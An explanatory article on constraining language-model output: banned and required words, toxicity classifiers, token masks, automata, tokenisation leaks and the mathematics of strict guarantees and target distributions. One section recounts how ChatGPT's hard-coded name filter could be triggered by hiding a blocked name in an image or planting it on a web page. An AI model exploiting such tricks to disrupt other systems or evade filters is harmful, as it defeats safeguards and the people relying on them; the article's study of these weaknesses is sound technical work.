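# Making language models include or avoid words and toxic content: methods and their guarantees

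## Constraints on what a language model writes

Controlled text generation means making a language model's output meet a requirement, such as containing a certain word, leaving out every word on a list, or being free of abuse. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next, and this procedure has no built-in way to enforce such a requirement, so developers have to add one. They can state the requirement in the instructions, train the model on suitable examples, block certain words as the model writes, or check the finished text and discard it if it fails.

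Some of these methods only make failure rarer, while others come with a proof. However, a developer can prove that a banned word never appears, or that every published text scores low on a toxicity measure, and still publish something that harms a reader.

### How a language model produces text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some text, the model returns a probability for every possible next word. In the book's running example, the text is "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. A program can generate text from these probabilities by sampling. It draws one of the four words at random according to their probabilities, adds it to the end of the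 text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

Real vocabularies are far larger, and their entries are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. In English most tokens are close to words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Different models also split the same word in different places, which makes banning a word harder than it sounds.

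The probabilities start out as raw scores. For each token the model computes a number, the logit, and a function with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to one. An adjustable number, the temperature τ, divides every logit beforehand. If *u*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, then

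*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / τ)

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens and a high one flattens them. With logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for the four words, Jurafsky and Martin get these probabilities:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | .95 | .05 | .00 | .00 |
| 0.5 | .59 | .32 | .07 | .02 |
| 1 | .44 | .33 | .15 | .08 |
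| 10 | .27 | .26 | .24 | .23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the program effectively always picks the most likely token, and the text becomes generic and repetitive. At temperature 1, the program picks an unlikely token fairly often because a real vocabulary contains so many of them, and the sentence becomes strange.

The zeros in the first row are due to rounding. At temperature 0.1, "your" still has a chance of about one in 63,000. Such small chances matter when a token must never appear. A token with a one in 100,000 chance at each step appears in roughly three of every thousand 300-token replies.

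The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Once "all" stands in the text, the example model gives "the" a probability of .77 as the next word, so the chance of getting "all the" is .44 × .77, or about .34. For a text *y* made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

*a*(*y*) = *a*(*y*₁) × *a*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) × … × *a*(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, in the form that *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) gives for any model that writes from left to right. If the model is answering a prompt, every factor depends on the prompt as well.

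A language model both generates texts and assigns a probability to every possible text. Any single text of realistic length has a tiny probability (thirty tokens with probability 1/2 each have a joint probability of less than one in a billion). The useful quantities are therefore sums over many texts, such as the total probability of all texts that contain a given word.

### The constraint as a yes-or-no test

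*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) uses *a* for the base model, which is the language model before any control is applied, and *b* for the constraint. The constraint is a test on a finished text *y*, where *b*(*y*) is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. The test can be as simple or as complicated as the developer likes. In slides on the same work, Kim and colleagues give a keyword checker, a toxicity detector and a check for leaks of personal information as examples.

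The acceptance rate is the probability that a single draw from the base model passes, and it equals the sum of *a*(*y*) × *b*(*y*) over all texts. At an acceptance rate of .999, a service that writes 100,000 texts a day has about 100 failures a day.

A lexical constraint is a test on which words or strings a text contains. An online shop that uses a model to write product descriptions might require each one to name the product, so *b*(*y*) = 1 exactly when the name occurs in *y*. A reading app for children might ban a list of words from its stories, so *b*(*y*) = 1 when none of them occurs in *y*. A few lines of code can run either test on any text, once someone has decided whether plurals, capitals and misspellings count.

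Once a forbidden word appears in a story, no continuation can undo the violation. A missing product name isn't a violation until the description ends, because the name may still appear. A program that steers the text token by token can therefore detect a violation of the children's list more easily than it can detect that a description is running out of room for the name.

No list of words defines toxicity, so a chatbot whose replies must not be toxic needs a different test. The developer passes each reply to a toxicity classifier, a separate model that scores text, usually between 0 and 1. To turn the score into a yes or no, the developer picks a threshold *t* and sets *b*(*y*) = 1 when the score is below *t*. With a threshold of .5, a reply that scores .3 passes and one that scores .6 fails, but with a threshold of .8 both pass.

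The best-known such classifier in research is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Its last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. They also point out that its score does not correspond to any real-world quantity. A score of .7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object, or that the text is twice as bad as one that scores .35. They say the same of classifiers of this type in general, so no threshold is naturally correct and someone has to choose one.

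Developers can instead use OpenAI's free moderation model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories, among them harassment, hate and self-harm. The model returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag, so developers can use OpenAI's flags or set their own thresholds for the scores. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. A text that passes today could therefore fail next year, whereas the children's word list changes only when somebody edits it.

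### Where control can act

A developer can intervene at four points between a request and the published text. The options at each point depend a good deal on the developer's access to the model. Most developers use the strongest models through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to a provider's computers and get text back.

| Point of control | What the developer changes | What it takes | Through an ordinary API? |
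| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt | The text that the model continues | Sending text | Yes |
| The weights | The model itself | A copy of the model, or a provider that runs the training | Only where the provider offers it |
| Each generation step | The next-token probabilities | Seeing the probabilities, or a setting that alters them | Partly, and not for every model |
| The finished text | Which texts get out | The text and a way to test it | Yes |

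Changing the prompt shifts every next-token probability but doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Companies put standing instructions into a system prompt, which their software places before the user's text. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long. Its instructions ranged from the length of bullet points to withholding information that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. The shop can put "always name the product" in its system prompt.

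Training changes a model's weights. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of general text, then on instructions with suitable responses, and then on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model by training it further on texts that satisfy the constraint. Barolo gives Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Companies keep the weights of proprietary models, so developers can fine-tune these models only if the company sells fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI has been winding its service down. Since 7 May 2026, organisations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start. Since 2 July, the same has applied to organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The next date on the schedule is 6 January 2027.

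Programs can control generation after the model has computed its probabilities for the next token and before a token is drawn. The simplest method is a token mask, which sets the probability of chosen tokens to zero. More complex methods use the probabilities to estimate which tokens still leave a good way to satisfy the constraint later. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can use all of these methods.

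Through an API the means are narrower. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, describes one setting that returns the log probability of each token in a reply and another that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of tokens the developer names. Adding −100 divides a token's odds by *e*¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits, which for practical purposes is a ban. OpenAI cautions that support for its settings differs between models, and the newer ones tend to offer less:

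- GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, takes no custom temperature and returns no log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).
- Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 answer any non-default temperature with an error, as Anthropic notes.
- Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, can do the same, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

A provider can also enforce a constraint on its own side. OpenAI does this for format by letting the developer supply a schema, which describes the fields a structured answer must have, and the output follows it. This helps developers who need a valid format but does little to ensure that the answer is polite.

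Once the text is complete, a program can run *b* on it. If the text fails, the developer can request another draft, repair the text, or return nothing, which is called abstention. None of this requires token probabilities. On models that support the setting, OpenAI's API can generate up to 128 drafts per request, and OpenAI bills for the tokens in all of them. The API can also return moderation scores with a reply. The scores don't change what the model writes, and it is up to the developer to act on them. Scoring sometimes fails and the API returns an error instead of a score, so the developer should decide in advance whether to send unscored replies.

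### Three questions to put to any method

Kim and colleagues start from three questions, which apply just as well to methods other than their own.

A method has a strict guarantee if it can never return a text that violates the constraint, that is, one with *b*(*y*) = 0. Many methods have only a compliance rate, which is the share of outputs that passed in some test. Even a perfect compliance rate is weaker than a strict guarantee, because a thousand passes in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about three in a thousand. A statistical guarantee falls between the two and bounds how often or how badly outputs fail, provided that certain assumptions hold.

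**How much else changes?** Kim and colleagues observe that a model that only ever produces one sentence, with the keyword in it, satisfies the constraint perfectly. The shop wants the descriptions that the base model would have written anyway, minus those that leave out the product name. The "target distribution" is roughly the exact version of this goal. Departures from it can be hard to notice because every text can still satisfy the constraint. For example, the product name might always appear in the opening words, or the children's stories might avoid any subject related to a listed word.

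Controlling what a model writes can take extra computing, money and time. Kim and colleagues use "cost" to mean the computing needed while the model is in use, such as for drafts that a method writes and discards. Training and running a classifier on every reply also cost money. Many chatbots show a reply word by word as the model writes it, but OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only when the whole reply is finished. By then the user has read most of it, unless the developer makes the user wait for the scores.

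## When a text contains or avoids a word

A program that checks whether a text contains a word can look for a run of letters, a whole word, any inflected form of the word, or a particular sequence of tokens. Any two of these definitions of "contains" give different results for some texts.

### Four definitions

The simplest test checks whether the word is a substring of the text, meaning that its letters appear in a row anywhere in the text. By this test, "Parisian" contains "Paris", and "class" and "passenger" contain "ass". If the children's reading app bans rude words as substrings, it can't publish a story that uses the word "class". Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town with an obscenity in its name. The same test can also accept a text that lacks a required word. If a shop requires the description of a lamp to include its name, Arc, a description that never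 names the lamp passes if it contains the word "search".

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) uses a whole-word test. The experiments give a model questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and forbid the obvious answer. A reply breaks the rule if it contains the word, in any capitalization, with no letter or digit directly before or after it. "PARIS", "Paris." and "Paris-based" count, but "Parisian" doesn't. The test would usually miss a keyword in the middle of a Chinese sentence, because Chinese is written without spaces between words and the keyword would have other characters on both sides.

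Sometimes inflected forms should count too. The benchmark CommonGen gives a model three to five concepts and asks for a natural sentence that uses all of them, in any inflection. For "car", "snow" and "drive", a correct answer is "the car drove through the snow". Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, test their system Ctrl-G on this benchmark and accept "snow", "snowing" or "snowy" for a single keyword. A substring search for "snow" finds all three, but one for "drive" misses "drove".

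A developer can list the forms by hand or use a stemmer, a program that cuts words down to a common stem. Stemmers make mistakes. The widely used Porter stemmer turns both "universe" and "university" into "univers", so banning one also bans the other. *Don't Say It!* (2026) describes this kind of over-blocking in language models that play Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without using any word on a forbidden list. One of its methods bans every token that begins with a forbidden stem or is itself the beginning of one. This sometimes blocked words that shared a root with a forbidden word but would have suited the description. If "snow" is on the list, the rule as written also bans the token "sn", which a model may need to write "snorkel".

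The remaining definition uses tokens. The program looks up how the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, splits the word, then searches the model's output for those tokens in that order. This is convenient for methods that act on each generation step, but it can give a different result from all the other definitions. In the table, a dot marks a made-up break between two tokens. The first three tests ignore capitalisation, and the token test looks for the word as a single token.

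| Word sought | What the model wrote | Substring | Whole word | Any inflection | Token sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | Paris·ian | yes | no | no | yes |
| ass | class | yes | no | no | no |
| snow | snowy | yes | no | yes | no |
| drive | drove | no | no | yes | no |
| Paris | PAR·IS | yes | yes | yes | no |
| snow | s·now | yes | yes | yes | no |
| snow | snwo | no | no | no | no |

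All four tests miss the misspelling in the last row. A developer can add common misspellings to a list of banned words, but a reader will recognise many more than anyone thinks to list. For the shop, missing a misspelling is the right result, because a description that misspells the product's name should fail.

Some keyword constraints in *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also specify a word's part of speech or meaning. One instruction asks for an email whose second sentence contains "demo" in lowercase, in the sense of a product demonstration. A string test can check the case and position, but it would also accept a sentence about a band's demo tape.

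A developer who needs both a ban and a requirement may want a different definition of "contains a word" for each. A broad definition is safer for a ban, although it rejects some harmless texts. A requirement is safer with a narrow definition, because a broad one accepts some texts that lack the word.

### Why banning a token sequence is not enough

Most current language models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, the tokeniser starts from single bytes and learns its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. To split a new text, it applies the same merges in the same order. The same text therefore always gives the same tokens, which researchers call its canonical tokenisation.

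The model's output doesn't go through this procedure, so the model can produce the same letters with tokens other than the canonical ones.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) draws the possibilities as a diagram. Each point is a position in the string, each arrow is a token that leads from one position to a later one, and every path from start to end is a way to split the string. The tokeniser in Zhang and colleagues' example splits "snowing" into two tokens. Suppose that these are "snow" and "ing", and that the vocabulary also contains "in" and "g". Then there are at least two paths:

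- snow → ing
- snow → in → g

If every fragment of "snowing" were a token, there would be 64 paths, because each of the six gaps between its letters may or may not be a break. The number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Suppose a developer requires the token sequence "snow", "ing". Any output with these two tokens in a row contains the string "snowing", so meeting the requirement guarantees the string. Requiring a token sequence doesn't always guarantee the whole word, since the single token "Paris" also occurs in "Paris", "ian". The requirement is also stricter than necessary, because it rejects a text that spells "snowing" with the other token sequence.

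A ban on the same sequence is different. Suppose the model has just written "It was" and gives "snow" a probability of .1 as the next token. After "snow", it gives "ing" .3 and "in" .0007. After "snow" and then "in", it gives "g" .5, since few other letters make sense there. Without a ban, the canonical path ("snow", "ing") has a probability of .1 × .3 = .03, and the other path ("snow", "in", "g") has a probability of .1 × .0007 × .5 = .000035.

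The developer then masks "ing" whenever it would follow "snow". The remaining probabilities after "snow" add up to .7, so the program divides each of them by .7 to make them add up to one. The probability of "in" rises from .0007 to .001, and the chance of "snow", "in", "g" rises to .1 × .001 × .5 = .00005. The ban has made the word 600 times rarer, but a service that reaches this point in 100,000 stories a day will still produce about five that contain it.

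The numbers in the example are invented, but research supports the two facts behind them. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the canonical tokenisation is in practice the most likely one and carries nearly all of a text's probability, so a leak through another tokenisation is normally rare. Such a leak is still possible because, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out, every sequence of tokens has a probability above zero. The 2024 finding comes from models without a ban, and a ban makes the other tokenisations more likely by removing the canonical one, as in the example.

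*Say Anything but This* (2026) observed such leaks. Its models sometimes made a "phantom edit", in which the tokens changed but the text stayed the same. After the researchers masked the tokens that had caused these edits, a small share remained because the models produced other token sequences for the same text.

One remedy is to allow only canonical sequences, which gives every other split a probability of zero. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) analyses generation under this rule. The developer still has to ban each written variant of the word, because capitals and a leading space can change the tokens. Rana counts four forms of a word (as given, lowercase, capitalised and uppercase), each with and without a leading space. "Paris" has six distinct variants, because the given form is already capitalised.

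A program also cannot rely on tokens to show where a word begins. Many vocabularies mark tokens that start a new word, but *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) reports that a test for this mark can miss the first token of a reply, words attached to punctuation, and numerals. Joining the tokens and testing the letters of the resulting text is safer.

### Automata

An automaton turns a definition of "contains" into an exact procedure. It reads a text one symbol at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. Zhang and colleagues use deterministic automata, in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Such an automaton consists of a set of states *Q*, a set of symbols Σ, a transition function δ, a start state *q*₀ and a set *F* of accepting states. It accepts a text if its state is in *F* when the text ends.

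Their first example is the constraint that the phrase "gets cold" must appear. If each word is one token, three states are enough:

| State | What the machine has read | Next token "gets" | Next token "cold" | Any other token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (start) | No part of the phrase that still matters | B | A | A |
| B | "gets" as the latest token | B | C | A |
| C (accepting) | The whole phrase | C | C | C |

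As the machine reads "She gets up when it gets cold outside", it starts in A and goes through A, B, A, A, A, B, C, C. The first "gets" moves it to B, but "up" returns it to A. The second "gets" moves it to B again, and "cold" then moves it to C. No later word can take it out of C, so it accepts the text.

For longer phrases, the difficult part is choosing which state the machine moves to after a mismatch. For example, the text "a step by step by step guide" contains the phrase "step by step guide". After matching the first "step by step", the machine needs "guide", but the next word is "by". If it returned to its start state, it would lose the second "step", where the full match begins, and miss the phrase.

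The Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, from 1977, avoids this by comparing the phrase with itself in advance. Each state's number is the length of the longest beginning of the phrase that matches the end of the text so far. After "step by step", the machine is in state 3. The next token is "by" instead of "guide", so the machine falls back to state 1, because the last "step" it read could also be the first word of the phrase. From there, "by" takes it to state 2, and the next two tokens, "step" and "guide", take it through state 3 to state 4, where it accepts. The machine never rereads a token, and a phrase of *n* tokens needs only *n* + 1 states.

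The Aho-Corasick algorithm, from 1975, does the same for many phrases at once. It arranges them in a tree, so that phrases with the same beginning share states. When the text stops matching one phrase, the machine can continue from the middle of another. Suppose the list contains "gets cold feet" and "cold showers", and the text is "she gets cold showers". After "gets cold", the token "showers" doesn't match "feet", so the machine falls back to the state for "cold" in "cold showers", and "showers" completes that phrase. This lets the children's app check a story for hundreds of words in one pass. Zhang and colleagues use the algorithm to accept any one of a keyword's inflections.

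Developers can also combine finished machines:

- For "and", a program runs two machines side by side and accepts if both accept. The state of the combined machine is a pair of states, one from each.
- For "or", it accepts if at least one of them does.
- For "not", it swaps the accepting and the non-accepting states.

To require "gets cold" and ban the token "snow", for instance, a developer pairs the three-state machine with a two-state machine that records whether "snow" has appeared. In three of the six resulting pairs, "snow" has already appeared, so the developer can merge them into a single dead state, a non-accepting state with no way out. Of the four states that remain, the only accepting one is for texts that contain "gets cold" but not "snow". A program can run this machine while the model writes and rule out any token that leads to the dead state.

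Combining machines can multiply their numbers of states, so the result can be large. Five keywords with three states each can need up to 3⁵ = 243 states. As Zhang and colleagues note, some automaton exists for every constraint on texts of limited length, so the practical question is whether a compact one exists. Words and phrases have compact automata, but the only known way to build an automaton that requires the right sense of "demo" is to list the acceptable texts.

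The "not" operation has the same problem with token sequences. If a machine reads tokens and accepts texts with "snow", "ing", its opposite accepts every text without that sequence, including one with "snow", "in", "g". To exclude the word however it is split into tokens, a developer can build the machine on letters and feed it each token letter by letter. A machine for "snowing" has states 0 to 7. The token "snow" takes it from state 0 to 4, and "ing" takes it from 4 to 7. If the model writes "in" and "g" instead, the machine goes from 4 to 6 and then also reaches 7.

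A machine that reads letters can also test for a whole word. Testing for "Paris" as a substring takes six states, one for each number of matched letters from zero to five. The whole-word test needs two more. The first means that the machine is inside some other word and can't start matching again until it reads a space or punctuation mark. The second means that the word has occurred and ended. After the "s" of "Paris", the "i" of "Parisian" leads to the first of these states, and a full stop leads to the second. The machine also accepts if the text ends right after the "s".

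### Word lists in deployed systems

At the end of November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot broke off whenever the name David Mayer came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports the same for the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user. The filter also blocked the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, but it did not apply to OpenAI's API.

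Users couldn't get round the filter by disguising the name in the prompt. 404 Media reports that a request to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended the chat. Only the answer would have contained the name, which is consistent with a filter on the output. Zittrain described the same failure for questions whose answer is his name (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that the name worked again by Tuesday, 3 December, but the others remained blocked. OpenAI didn't explain the remaining blocks, which Ars Technica links to complaints about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, and OpenAI had agreed to filter out the claim. Techdirt's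 *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* dismissed this explanation for the blocks as speculation. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, also suspects that his name was blocked because of a false story, an invented accusation of sexual harassment, and writes that OpenAI never contacted him.

If the aim was to prevent defamation, blocking the name is a very broad way to do it, since it stops true sentences about the person as well as false ones. It also affects everyone else with the same name. A theatre historian in Manchester was named David Mayer, and a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the name too. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a David Mayer. Outsiders could also exploit the filter. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside hid the name in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed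 the picture. Similarly, a website owner could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

In China, word lists are part of the official safety standards for generative AI. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document in February 2024, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 under the title Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The figures are nearly the same in both, but the keyword library has a different status:

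| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the keyword library | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |
| Keywords per risk | At least 200 for each of 8 risks to "socialist core values", at least 100 for each of 9 kinds of discrimination | The same |
| Updates | At least weekly | At least weekly |
| Status of these figures | Recommended | In an appendix "for reference" |
| Outputs that must pass | At least 90% | At least 90% |

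The minimums for each risk add up to only 2,500 keywords, so providers choose the topics for most of the library. They use keywords to filter training data and to screen what users type. The 2025 standard adds a requirement that providers use keyword libraries or similar technology to review the output of models that run on a user's own device.

To test outputs, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 and checks the model's answers. An answer passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert the state to infringement of privacy. TC260 requires a pass rate of at least 90% in each of three checks, one by people, one by keywords and one by a classifier. A model can therefore pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, so the test establishes only a compliance rate, which is far from a strict guarantee.

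TC260 specifies the size of the library but not how to match its entries against a text. The whole-word test is of little use in Chinese, and a provider who matches substrings will block some harmless sentences. A separate test limits such overblocking. The provider asks the model at least 300 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, customs and the political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The provider also asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

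## Strict guarantees and the distribution they should preserve

A model can pass the Chinese tests with one bad answer in ten. The children's reading app needs a stronger promise, that no listed word ever appears in a story. Kim and colleagues write such a promise as a condition on probabilities. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that a method returns the text *y*, the method has a strict guarantee when, for every *y*,

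*p*(*y*) > 0 implies *b*(*y*) = 1

A text that fails the constraint must therefore have a probability of exactly zero.

### What each kind of guarantee leaves open

Even a perfect compliance rate can't establish a strict guarantee, so the developer has to prove it from how the method works. A statistical guarantee also has a proof, but it is weaker. For example, it may be that at most 1% of replies fail as long as future questions resemble those in the developer's sample.

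Even a strict guarantee covers only the texts that a method returns, and the method may take very long to return one. Rejection sampling, for example, draws complete texts until one passes. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 drafts had the required format. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would all fail about 2% of the time. If a developer limits the number of drafts, the program will sometimes return nothing.

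Methods that block tokens can instead fail when they reach a length limit. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes data in JSON, where every opening brace needs a closing one. An ordinary mask allows another opening brace at every step, because the model could still close them all later. If the text reaches the limit first, the program returns invalid JSON even though every step was valid. The shop has the same problem if its program doesn't let a description end before the product name appears, but cuts it off at 200 tokens. Dang and colleagues avoid this by also masking tokens that leave too little room to finish.

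Some guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a draft that the model wrote under a mask, so it already satisfies the constraint. Their program cuts the draft at a random point and lets the model rewrite the rest under the same mask. It then keeps either the old or the new version at random, with odds that depend partly on how probable each is under the base model. Both versions satisfy the constraint, so the program can stop at any time without violating it. The method also aims to return each acceptable text with the right frequency. They prove that the error in these frequencies shrinks to zero as the number of rewrites goes to infinity, and rely on experiments to show how quickly it shrinks in practice.

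### The target distribution

The right frequencies matter because a program that answers every request with "This is the Arc lamp" is strict but useless. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, which is to change the base model as little as possible. Together, the two requirements lead to the target distribution

*g*(*y*) = *a*(*y*) *b*(*y*) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ *a*(*y*) *b*(*y*)

The factor *b*(*y*) removes every text that fails. The probabilities of the remaining texts add up to *Z*, the acceptance rate of the base model, so dividing by *Z* makes them add up to one again. This scales the probability of every acceptable text by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. In Kim and colleagues' example, the base model is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa. If both sentences pass, the first is still 100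 times more likely under *g*.

The formula also defines *g*(*y*) as the conditional probability that the base model writes *y*, given that it writes something that passes. Drawing texts from the base model and keeping only those that pass therefore gives samples that follow *g*.

The target distribution is also the closest to the base model among all distributions that always pass, if KL divergence is the measure of closeness. For two distributions *p* and *a*,

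KL(*p* ‖ *a*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*) / *a*(*y*))

This divergence is the average, over texts drawn from *p*, of the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under *p* to its probability under *a*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be any distribution that only produces texts that pass. For those texts *a*(*y*) = *Z* *g*(*y*), so

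log(*p*(*y*) / *a*(*y*)) = log(*p*(*y*) / *g*(*y*)) − log *Z*

Averaging both sides over texts drawn from *p* gives

KL(*p* ‖ *a*) = KL(*p* ‖ *g*) − log *Z*

The developer can't change −log *Z*, which depends only on the base model and the constraint. The other term reaches its minimum of zero when *p* = *g*, so the minimum divergence from the base model is −log *Z*. If half of the base model's descriptions name the lamp, this minimum is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the base model writes "This is the Arc lamp" once in a million descriptions, the one-sentence program has a divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

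This definition is older than Kim and colleagues' work. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) derived it in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* as a special case of a more general framework. Their framework can also require, for example, that every text is about sports and that half of the texts mention a female character. No constraint *b* can express the second requirement, because *b* is evaluated on one text at a time.

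A target distribution that stays close to the base model keeps that model's mistakes and can make them more likely. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 97% of the time, "the City of Light" 2% and "Lyon" 1%. A developer bans the word "Paris". The target distribution keeps the 2:1 ratio between the other two answers, so it gives "Lyon" a third of the time. Kim and colleagues write that *g* doesn't distort the model's knowledge over the texts that pass. This is true of the ratios, but a user now gets the wrong answer 33 times as often. The target also keeps any insult that *b* misses, and makes it slightly more likely.

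### Why blocking a word changes the words before it

Masking the forbidden word wherever it could appear does not produce the target distribution, as a small example shows. The base model writes a two-word text that starts with A or B, each with probability .5. The second word is the forbidden one with probability .9 after A and .1 after B.

| Text | Base model | Target distribution | With the forbidden word masked |
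| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, then the forbidden word | .45 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then an allowed word | .05 | .1 | .5 |
| B, then the forbidden word | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then an allowed word | .45 | .9 | .5 |

The texts that pass have a total probability of .5, so the target distribution doubles the probability of each one. Under this distribution, only 10% of texts open with A, because texts that open with A rarely pass. The mask doesn't change the opening, since neither A nor B is forbidden, so the masked model still opens with A half of the time. After A, the mask removes the forbidden word and moves its probability to the allowed one.

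The KL divergence from the target distribution to the masked one is

.1 × log(.1 / .5) + .9 × log(.9 / .5) ≈ 0.37 nats

A text drawn from the target distribution is about 1.45 times as likely under the target as under the masked model, using the geometric mean. Ten such texts together are typically about 40 times as likely under the target, so the difference is easy to detect.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains the general cause, which is that masking divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total at each step. After A the total is .1, so the acceptable text becomes ten times as likely. After B it is .9, so the increase is only 1.11 times. Each masked step makes the smallest possible change, in KL divergence, to the next-token probabilities, but the steps together don't make the smallest possible change to the distribution over whole texts.

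The exact rule needs to look ahead. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states it with a survival probability *h*, the chance that the base model will end up with a passing text if it continues from the current point. For a possible next token *v*, *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives

*g*(*v* | text so far) = *a*(*v* | text so far) × *h*(text so far, then *v*) / *h*(text so far)

In the example, *h* starts at .5, falls to .1 after A and rises to .9 after B. The rule gives A a probability of .5 × .1 / .5 = .1, as it should. If the forbidden word were equally likely after A and B, the correction would be the same for both, and simple masking would match the target.

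In ordinary text, the two openings are rarely equal. Kim and colleagues imagine a ban on the word "malaria". A sentence about mosquitoes spreading and raising the risk of something often leads to that word, so the target distribution makes the sentence less likely from the start. A masked model begins the sentence as often as before and then has to finish it with some other risk.

The size of a distortion also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. A model that always writes B and then the allowed word never produces a text that opens with A. Its KL(*p* ‖ *g*) is only 0.11 nats, less than the masked model's 0.51, but its KL(*g* ‖ *p*) is infinite because the target sometimes produces texts that open with A. Kim and colleagues evaluate their outputs with KL(*g* ‖ *p*), which penalises lost variety heavily.

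### Why fine-tuning cannot be strict

A developer could also teach the model the target distribution by drawing many texts from the base model, deleting those that contain the word "bad" and fine-tuning the model on the rest. Kim and colleagues explain why this doesn't give a strict guarantee. Softmax can't produce an exact zero, because *e* to any finite power is greater than zero. Fine-tuning changes the logits but keeps the softmax, so "bad" still has some probability at every step. The probability of a text is a product of these nonzero probabilities, so the fine-tuned model can still write any text that the base model could.

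The argument applies to every method that only changes the weights. Kim and colleagues give PPO and DPO, two common ways of training models on human preferences, as examples. They also expect fine-tuning to be inefficient in the case of "bad", because the remaining texts contain no examples of what to avoid.

Even if training reduces the chance of "bad" to one in a billion at each step, a service that writes 100,000 replies of 300 tokens a day will produce the word about once a month. And if one in a billion is only the average, the chance can be much higher after an unusual prompt.

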